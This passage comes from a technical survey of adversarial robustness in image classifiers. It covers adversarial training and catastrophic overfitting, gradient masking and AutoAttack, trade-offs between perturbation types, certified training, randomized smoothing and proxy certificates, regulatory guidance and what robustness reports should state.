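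You and Lee changed the loss. Let z be the network's scores for the unaltered picture, z′ its scores for the attacked one, and p the probabilities that it derives from z. If y is the one-hot label, then

L(z′) ≤ L(z) + (z′ − z) · (p − y) + ¼‖z′ − z‖²

The first two terms on the right are a linear approximation of the loss around z, and the third allows for the greatest curvature that the cross-entropy loss can have. Suppose the first of two labels is correct and an attack changes their scores from (2, 0) to (1, 1). The loss at z is 0.13, the linear term adds 0.24 and the curvature term adds 0.50, so the bound is 0.87, while the true loss under attack is 0.69. Minimising the bound trains the network to keep its scores steady under attack as well as to answer correctly.

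The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results for networks trained without and then with the bound.

| Training attack | Unaltered pictures | PGD, 50 steps and 10 restarts | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 84.3% → 71.1% | 44.7% → 41.5% | 43.3% → 38.5% |
| FGSM, stronger noise without clipping | 81.2% → 80.8% | 47.4% → 49.6% | 45.2% → 47.0% |
| FGSM with gradient alignment | 82.9% → 79.8% | 47.7% → 50.8% | 45.8% → 47.3% |
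| FGSM, starting from earlier attacks | 81.5% → 80.5% | 51.8% → 52.4% | 48.4% → 48.4% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.5% → 80.2% | 51.8% → 53.4% | 48.3% → 49.9% |

For the version with stronger noise, the bound raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.8 points and increased training time only from 0.58 to 0.70 hours. The bound made FGSM with a random start worse, which You and Lee attribute to the poor quality of that method's attacks.

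The bound limits the loss only at the picture that the attack produced, which may not be the worst picture in the budget. In the bent-curve example, it would constrain the network at an increase of 8 and leave the errors between 2 and 7 in place. Bound propagation covers the whole budget but lowers accuracy more.

### Misleading gradients

After a collapse, the gradient no longer leads an attacker to nearby inputs that the network misclassifies, even though such inputs exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. It inflates accuracy measured under attack, because every failed attack counts as a correct classification.

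Adding a few steps to the attack may not reveal that a network has only fitted its training attack. In Pan's collapsed network, accuracy under 3-step PGD rose to 86% while 10-step PGD broke the network. Just after the collapse, it had classified only 80% of unaltered pictures correctly. An effective attack never raises accuracy, because the attacker can always leave a picture unchanged. Accuracy that is higher under attack than on the same pictures unaltered therefore proves that the attack is failing.

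Gradients can mislead an attack even without curvature in the loss. Suppose a network's score for the correct label is 2 higher than its next-highest score. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change any predicted label, so robust accuracy stays the same. But the lead is now 200, so the probability of a wrong label is about e⁻²⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then also zero, and PGD never leaves its starting point. A milder form of this may explain why the loss-scaling version of MLCAT did much better under PGD than under AutoAttack.

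AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, combines four attacks that fail in different circumstances:

- A version of PGD that chooses its own step sizes, so that a badly chosen step cannot flatter the network.
- The same attack with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. It divides the lead of the correct label by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 5, 3 and 1 the ratio is 2/4, and for 500, 300 and 100 it is still 2/4.
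- An attack that searches for the smallest change across the decision boundary.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so misleading ones do not affect it.

A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail, so the measured accuracy cannot be higher than the accuracy under any one of them.

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained networks with more than twenty fast adversarial training methods under the same conditions, three times each. One method, ELLE, penalises curvature in the loss. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy averaged 47.2% under 50-step PGD but 32.5% under AutoAttack, with standard deviations of 8.8 and 25.3 points. If two of the three runs had nearly equal results, these figures imply that the third scored about 37% under PGD and 3% under AutoAttack, so the PGD test would have made a network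 with almost no robustness look moderately robust.

The benchmark also weakens the claim that single-step training has caught up with PGD training. Its best published fast method on CIFAR-10 reached 50.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.3% for PGD training. But the fast methods all average their weights, and PGD training reached 50.5% with the same averaging, though it took about two hours while the fast method took 50 minutes.

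AutoAttack is still a fixed procedure, and someone who studies a particular defence can often design a stronger attack. Dividing the scores of the scaled network above by 100 makes ordinary PGD effective again. An attacker can average the gradient over many noisy copies when a defence adds random noise, as the attacks on smoothed classifiers do. These attacks must be designed separately for each defence, so papers that compare many methods rely on AutoAttack.

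Some AutoAttack results are also reassuring. After the two versions of PGD had run on Pan's networks, AutoAttack's last two attacks lowered accuracy by at most another 0.02 points. If PGD had missed many errors because the gradients were uninformative, the attack that doesn't use gradients would probably have found some of them.

### Robustness to one kind of change

The CIFAR-10 network that Huang and colleagues tested was trained only against ℓ∞ changes, but it still classified 69.8% of pictures correctly under ℓ2 attacks of length 0.5. Much of its robustness carried over, possibly because many ℓ2 changes of this size also fit within the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over n pixel values, each value moves by 0.5/√n, which exceeds the budget only when n is below about 254, or 8% of the picture's 3,072 values. The network's training did not include such concentrated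 changes.

The mismatch is larger in the other direction, because a change within the ℓ∞ budget can have an ℓ2 norm three and a half times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) ran 32 attacks of five types against networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. They found that robustness to one type does not always bring robustness to another and can even reduce it. They also advised testing each type at many sizes, because a comparison at a single size can misrepresent how well robustness transfers.

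### Training against several kinds of change

The direct response is to train against several attacks. For each image, the programmer can run one attack per norm and train on the result with the highest loss, or train on all the results together. With 10-step attacks in three norms, the first option takes 31 gradient computations per batch, compared with 11 for a single attack.

There is a cost in robustness as well as in computing time. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that in a simple statistical model, robustness to one kind of change can exclude robustness to another. A reduced version of their argument uses two classes, + and −, and inputs with 101 values:

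- One strong value equals +1 for class + and −1 for class −.
- Each of 100 weak values averages +0.2 for class + and −0.2 for class −, with independent noise of standard deviation 1.

If an attacker may change every value by up to 0.4 (an ℓ∞ budget), a classifier that uses only the strong value is always right, because +1 can fall no lower than 0.6. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 2, which limits the sum of the changes, can turn the strong value from +1 into −1, so the same classifier is always wrong. Against this second attacker, a classifier that averages the 100 weak values is right about 96% of the time, because a total change of 2 moves their average by only 0.02.

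A classifier can handle either threat alone, but not an attacker who can choose between them for each input. For class +, the attacker lowers all the weak values by 0.4, so that they average −0.2, and leaves the strong value at +1. For class −, the attacker raises the strong value from −1 to +1 and leaves the weak values averaging −0.2. The attacked inputs of the two classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart, and accuracy under attack cannot exceed 50% if the classes are equally common.

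The budgets in this example are large enough to erase one kind of evidence completely, and real images contain many more kinds. Still, Tramèr and Boneh found a similar trade-off on MNIST and CIFAR-10. No network they trained against several attacks was as robust to each one as a network trained against that attack alone. On MNIST, training against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together achieved only about 50% accuracy. They traced this to misleading gradients, which kept the training attacks from finding errors.

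### What the training objective asks for

Adversarial training is meant to minimize the loss under the worst allowed change. Catastrophic overfitting is a failure to do this, because the bent curve still has a high loss under that change. Replacing FGSM with PGD raises the measured loss from 0.10 to at least 1.5, so straightening the curve now lowers the training loss.

Neither a better attack within the same ℓ∞ budget nor certified training helps against rotations, because the training objective contains no term for rotation. It assigns the same value to two networks that are equally accurate throughout the budget, even if only one of them also handles rotated images. A network can therefore meet the objective and still fail on rotated images, and it is a mistake to expect otherwise.

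The specification is only part of the explanation, because engineers cannot simply include every harmful change in the budget. They would have to list the changes in advance and have an attack for each, and the example with two classes shows that it may be impossible to meet all the requirements at once. Training can also produce some robustness to changes outside the budget, as the 69.8% under ℓ2 attacks shows. Researchers have to test how much of this robustness a given network has separately for each kind of change.

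## How far reported robustness figures can be trusted

A network's attack-tested accuracy may be higher than its robust accuracy, and its certified accuracy may be lower. Adding an attack to the test can only lower the attack-tested accuracy, as when AutoAttack cut ELLE's average from 47.2% to 32.5%. A better certifier can only raise the certified accuracy. In an extreme example from *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026), a CIFAR-10 network's verified accuracy under ℓ2 changes of up to 24/255 ranges from 0% to 58%, depending on the certifier. A low certified accuracy may therefore be due more to the certifier than to the network.

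This difference is a large part of the case for certificates. Cullen and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of certification, describe how single-step attacks led to adversarial training, then to multi-step attacks, and then to new defences that attackers also broke. A sound certificate avoids this cycle because, if it was true of a network and an input in 2018, it is still true of them today.

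### Overfitting in certified training

Certified training can overfit too. A network that fits its training pictures too closely may mislabel new ones, or label them correctly by too small a margin to certify. Either lowers its certified accuracy on test data, but neither makes a sound certificate false. The certifier computes each guarantee from the finished weights and the input, so the guarantee's validity doesn't depend on how the network was trained. If overfitting lowers certified accuracy from 36% to 33% on 10,000 test pictures, the number of correct, certified predictions drops from 3,600 to 3,300, but the guarantees on those 3,300 are no less valid.

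Nobody appears to have published a study of whether certified accuracy falls late in training, as accuracy under attack does. The time verification takes may be one reason. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) needed 1,311 hours to verify the best networks from one training method on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Reducing the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image cut this to 208 hours without changing which networks came out best, so a study over many epochs may now be feasible.

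The decline might well be smaller than in adversarial training, because training on interval bounds makes a close fit difficult. But *LipNeXt* (2026), which scales Lipschitz networks to billions of parameters, reports that certified accuracy fell as the networks were enlarged further and trained with extra data, even though accuracy on unaltered pictures kept rising. Overfitting could explain this, but so could larger networks labelling more pictures correctly by smaller margins.

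Researchers also combine adversarial and certified methods. According to *Breaking certified defenses*, Salman and colleagues enlarged the certified radii of randomized smoothing in 2019 by training on adversarial examples made for the smoothed classifier. This trains the network to label noisy copies of a picture consistently, even where an attack has made them likely to get different labels. The radius grows with the size of the majority that gets the same label. If this training overfitted, the majorities on new pictures would shrink, and so would the reported radii.

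Certified training can in turn help against catastrophic overfitting. De Palma and Durand (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, found that a certified training method can prevent the collapse under single-step attacks if it is tuned for that purpose. In some settings it also matched training on multi-step attacks. Methods of this kind typically minimise a weighted sum of two losses:

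(1 − w) · (loss at the attacked picture) + w · (upper bound on the loss over the whole budget)

The bent loss curve from the discussion of FGSM shows why this can work and why the weight matters. Its loss is 0.10 where the single step lands and 2.20 at its peak, while the straight curve's loss is 0.60 at both. With exact bounds and w = 0.3, the bent curve's training loss is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 2.20 = 0.73, which is higher than the straight curve's 0.60. With w = 0.1, the bent curve's training loss is only 0.31, so training would still lead to the collapse. Interval bounds are much looser than exact bounds and add a larger loss, so much smaller weights can be enough in practice.

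### Why the best certified and attack-tested figures differ

The standard comparison uses CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. *Lipschitz Thinking* puts the best accuracy under attack at 74%. The best certified accuracy in a recent comparison, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), is 40.39%. SortNet achieved this figure, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls it the best of the networks designed so that a change to the input never causes a larger change in the output.

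The gap of 34 points might come from loose bounds, weak attacks or performance lost by training a network that a certifier can handle. Melis and colleagues provide the figures to separate these explanations. Their method, AD-CERT, adds an interval-bound loss to adversarial distillation. The adversarially trained teacher and the student have the same seven-layer design.

| ℓ∞ budget | Network | Unaltered | AutoAttack | Certified |
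|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

For the student at 8/255, the accuracy measured by AutoAttack and the accuracy proved by the certifier differ by only 0.85 points, so loose bounds and missed attacks together affect at most 85 of 10,000 images. This supports trusting AutoAttack's results, but only for networks like this one, whose training also makes them easy to analyse.

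The teacher's accuracy is 5.3 points higher than the student's under AutoAttack and 20 points higher on unaltered pictures. These differences are only a rough measure of how much certifiable training reduces accuracy, because the teacher's robust accuracy could lie anywhere below 41.99%. The entry "about 0%" means that the certifier failed on the first ten pictures, with 1,000 seconds for each. Ten failures out of ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 26%.

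Most of the gap between the best certified accuracy and the best attack-tested accuracy comes from differences in network size and training data. The teacher's 41.99% is 32 points below the record of 74%, although both networks were adversarially trained. The record network is far larger and was trained on 300 million generated images. It is uncertain how much certified training would gain from the same resources, and the LipNeXt result suggests that a gain is not guaranteed.

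The record network would be no more robust than SortNet only if the attacks had missed failures on about a third of all test pictures. That seems unlikely, but robustness estimates from attacks have been too high by that much before, and only a certificate could rule it out.

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can also rank networks in opposite orders. At 2/255, Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with CC-DIST, another method that learns from a robust teacher. AD-CERT had a certified accuracy of 65.20% and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 68.38%, while CC-DIST had 59.80% and 69.97%. AD-CERT has the better guarantee, but either network could be the more robust one, because the range between AD-CERT's two figures lies entirely inside the range for CC-DIST.

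### Sampling error and tuning on the test set

Certified accuracy on a test set is an estimate, even if every certificate is correct. For a share p measured on n pictures, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 500, the margin is 4.4 percentage points. The earlier figure of 5.5 points came from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a wider margin. A certified accuracy of 49% on 500 ImageNet images is thus compatible with about 45% to 53% on new images of the same kind. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 9,600 images. At the 110 seconds per image that Cohen and colleagues reported, that means 12 days of computing instead of 15 hours.

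By comparison, the smoothing certificates' failure rate of 0.001 hardly matters.

Comparisons between two classifiers are more precise if both are tested on the same pictures, because only the pictures on which they differ count. If they differ on 50 of 500 pictures, the margin of error for the difference in their scores is about 2.8 points. If each is tested on its own 500 pictures, the margin is 6.2 points. A reported improvement of two points on 500 pictures is weak evidence in either case.

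Even with 10,000 images, some published improvements are too small to interpret. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, AD-CERT leads the next-best ReLU network by 0.32 points. In a second comparison with the same settings, its certified accuracy was 0.24 points lower. AD-CERT is only 0.56 points ahead of a well-tuned version of the interval bound training that Gowal and colleagues introduced in 2018. Kaulen and colleagues likewise conclude that progress at this budget has stalled.

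They also criticise the common practice in certified training of choosing settings, such as the learning rate and the weight on the bounds, by trying many combinations and keeping the one that does best on the test set. This overstates the chosen combination's result, as choosing the epoch on the test set does. If 300 combinations were equally good and each result had an independent random error of half a point, the best would look about 1.4 points better than it is. The true bias is smaller, because results on the same images rise and fall together, but it may not be small compared with improvements of 0.3 points.

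To measure the effect of tuning on the test set, Kaulen and colleagues repeated their search for two CIFAR-10 budgets, this time choosing settings on a held-out fifth of the training images. Every method then did worse on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier papers substantially overestimated performance on new data. If the final networks trained on only the other four fifths, some of the difference is due to the smaller training set.

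A single figure can also mislead because certified training trades ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues recommend reporting the whole range of trade-offs a method can reach. When they did this, CROWN-IBP, an older method, gained almost 6 points of ordinary accuracy at 2/255 over its best published result. Some newer methods had therefore looked better partly because their developers had tuned them more carefully.

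None of these margins applies to images unlike those tested. Cullen and colleagues warn that MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are too narrow to predict how well certification will work on an operator's own data.

### Which classifier a smoothing certificate covers

A certificate from randomized smoothing applies to the majority vote over predictions on noisy copies of an image, not to the underlying network's prediction on the original image.

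Suppose that inputs are points on a line and that a network labels everything A, except for points between 0.10 and 0.11, which it labels B. With noise of σ = 0.5 around the input 0, about 0.8% of the noisy copies fall in that interval. The label A wins 99.2% of the votes, which gives a certified radius of

0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.992) ≈ 1.2

The smoothed classifier predicts A everywhere within 1.2 of the input, but the underlying network predicts B at a point 0.105 away, so an attacker who can query the network directly needs only a tiny change. An operator who quotes the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy but runs the network once per picture to save time has no robustness guarantee.

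Taking fewer votes also changes the classifier. With two labels, if the correct one would win 60% of the votes, a vote over 50 noisy copies still picks the wrong one about 6% of the time. The certificate applies to the label that would win a vote over every possible copy, which may differ from the label the system returns.

### Cheaper certificates with an accepted error rate

The proxy certificates of Zargarbashi and colleagues address the cost of all this voting. The idea is to run the full certifier on a few hundred pictures in advance and use the results to calibrate a cheap substitute:

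1. The operator collects unlabelled pictures like those the system will receive and runs the full certifier on each.
2. The operator adds noise to each picture once, runs the network and records its confidence. The proxy will approve an input if this confidence exceeds a threshold.
3. The operator sets the threshold just high enough that the proxy approves very few of the pictures that the full certifier rejected.

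Only the rejected pictures matter, because an attack within the radius cannot change the prediction on a picture with a sound certificate. The attacker can still make the proxy more likely to approve, however, so the threshold has to allow for that. If the operator tolerates false approvals on 5% of inputs, the number k of rejected pictures that the proxy may approve, out of n, must satisfy

(1 + k)/(n + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ)

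The right-hand side is the 5% tolerance minus the most that a change of length r could raise the chance of approval. For r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 2.7%, so with 500 pictures k can be at most 12.

The table gives this limit for 500 calibration images and the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The error is measured as a share of all images.

| Radius | Largest k | Full certifier approves | Proxy approves | Measured error |
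|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.29% |
| 0.25 | 7 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.25% |
| 0.50 | 1 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.26% |
| 0.75 | none possible | 45.5% | – | – |

At a radius of 0.75, even k = 0 fails to meet the limit, and the operator would need about 1,200 calibration pictures. A version with much more calibration reached this radius on a vision transformer and approved 38.9% of pictures, compared with 59.8% for the full certifier.

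An operator can also run the full certifier only on inputs that the proxy refuses. At a radius of 0.14, this takes an average of 829 runs of the network per picture, compared with 51 for the proxy alone and 2,000 for the full certifier alone. It approves 72.35% of pictures, 2.29 points more than the full certifier alone. This excess equals the measured error, so the extra approvals are pictures that the full certifier would have refused.

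The 5% tolerance is a share of all inputs, not just the approved ones. If the proxy approves 29% of inputs and false approvals make up 5% of all inputs, 17% of the approvals are false. The measured errors were much lower, at under 1% of approvals for a radius of 0.5.

Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest their method for tasks where a bounded error rate is acceptable, such as auditing large datasets, monitoring robustness, or deciding which inputs need the full certifier. The guarantee assumes that the original images resemble the calibration images and that the attacker only alters them. An attacker who also chooses the originals could pick more of them from classes where the proxy errs more often.

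A proxy's certified accuracy is no longer a lower bound on robust accuracy, so it does not belong in the same column as other certified figures. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, the proxy reached 48.5%, full smoothing 56.1%, and the best LipNeXt network 41.2%. LipNeXt needs only one run per image and guarantees its result for each input. Zargarbashi and colleagues caution against comparing these figures directly.

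### Recommendations and official guidance

Cullen and colleagues recommend using a certificate alongside other safeguards, such as fixed rules, automatic screening and human review, and showing it only to people with trusted access to the model. They ask researchers to put certified radii in context, since a ball of radius 2 around an image might contain many ordinary pictures in one dataset and none in another. They also want papers to report memory use, computing time and how much of the work can run in parallel. An annual competition already compares bound-propagation certifiers under equal conditions, but it leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz methods.

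For software, Cullen and colleagues recommend following the model of OpenDP, an open differential privacy project whose contributors check both code and proofs. The false certificates caused by rounding and programming errors support this recommendation well. Their advice to combine certificates with other safeguards is plausible but untested, and they admit that academics have little access to the organisations where they could test it.

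They also reject the argument that clear communication can wait because certification is still basic research for technical users. People without technical training may misread the results too. Stating the scope of the results clearly would address most of this concern.

Cullen and colleagues cite the security standard ISO/IEC 27001:2022 and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute NIST, both of which treat risk management as continuous monitoring. A certified accuracy measured once before release fits poorly with that approach. Cullen and colleagues nevertheless think that simply recording certificates may be enough for a small organisation to satisfy an auditor.

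*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) is a catalogue for the people drafting standards and codes of practice under the EU's AI Act. It lists adversarial training and robustness certificates as ways of managing risk, and robust overfitting and the use of certificates to guide attacks as sources of risk. The entry on exploiting certificates covers attacks that land just outside the certified region, as in *Et Tu Certifications*, but not spoofed certificates or forced refusals.

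The catalogue marks certificates as "experimental", but not adversarial training. This could matter legally because safety rules such as the AI Act require companies to take account of the state of the art. The European Commission's definition of that term, which Gipiškis and colleagues quote, does not necessarily include research still at an experimental stage. On that reading, a company would probably not have to use certificates.

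The catalogue is a proposal, not an official standard, and it concerns general-purpose AI, whereas most of the evidence on both problems comes from image classifiers. Its description of certificates as limited to pixel changes in particular norms is too narrow, since Zargarbashi and colleagues used a certifier for text. On a set of news articles, the certifier certified 89% of predictions against the insertion of one word or word fragment and 15% against the insertion of five.

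### What a report must state

A reader can check a robustness figure only if the report gives the following:

- **The threat model.** This means the norm, the budget, the scale of the pixel values and what the attacker knows.
- **Both accuracies for the same network and pictures.** The difference between them is the share of pictures that neither the attack nor the certifier could settle.
- **The test pictures.** The report should say how many there were, how the researchers picked them and how large the margin of error is.
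- **How the researchers chose the network.** They should name the data they used to pick the settings and the epoch, and give accuracy under attack at both the best and the last epoch.
- **The attack.** Its steps, step size and restarts matter, and so does any attempt to adapt it to the defence.
- **The certifier.** For bound propagation, the result depends on the time limit per picture. For smoothing, it depends on the noise, the number of votes and the failure rate. The report should also say whether the guarantee holds for each input or only on average.
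- **The deployed system.** Readers need to know whether it uses the same classifier, the same number of votes and the same numerical precision as the test.
- **Refusals and wrong certificates.** An operator needs the share of ordinary inputs that the system refuses, the share of certified labels that are wrong, and the share of inputs certified at twice the radius, which limits how many refusals an attacker can force with small changes.
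- **The weights and the code.** Without them, nobody else can try a stronger attack or a better certifier on the same network.
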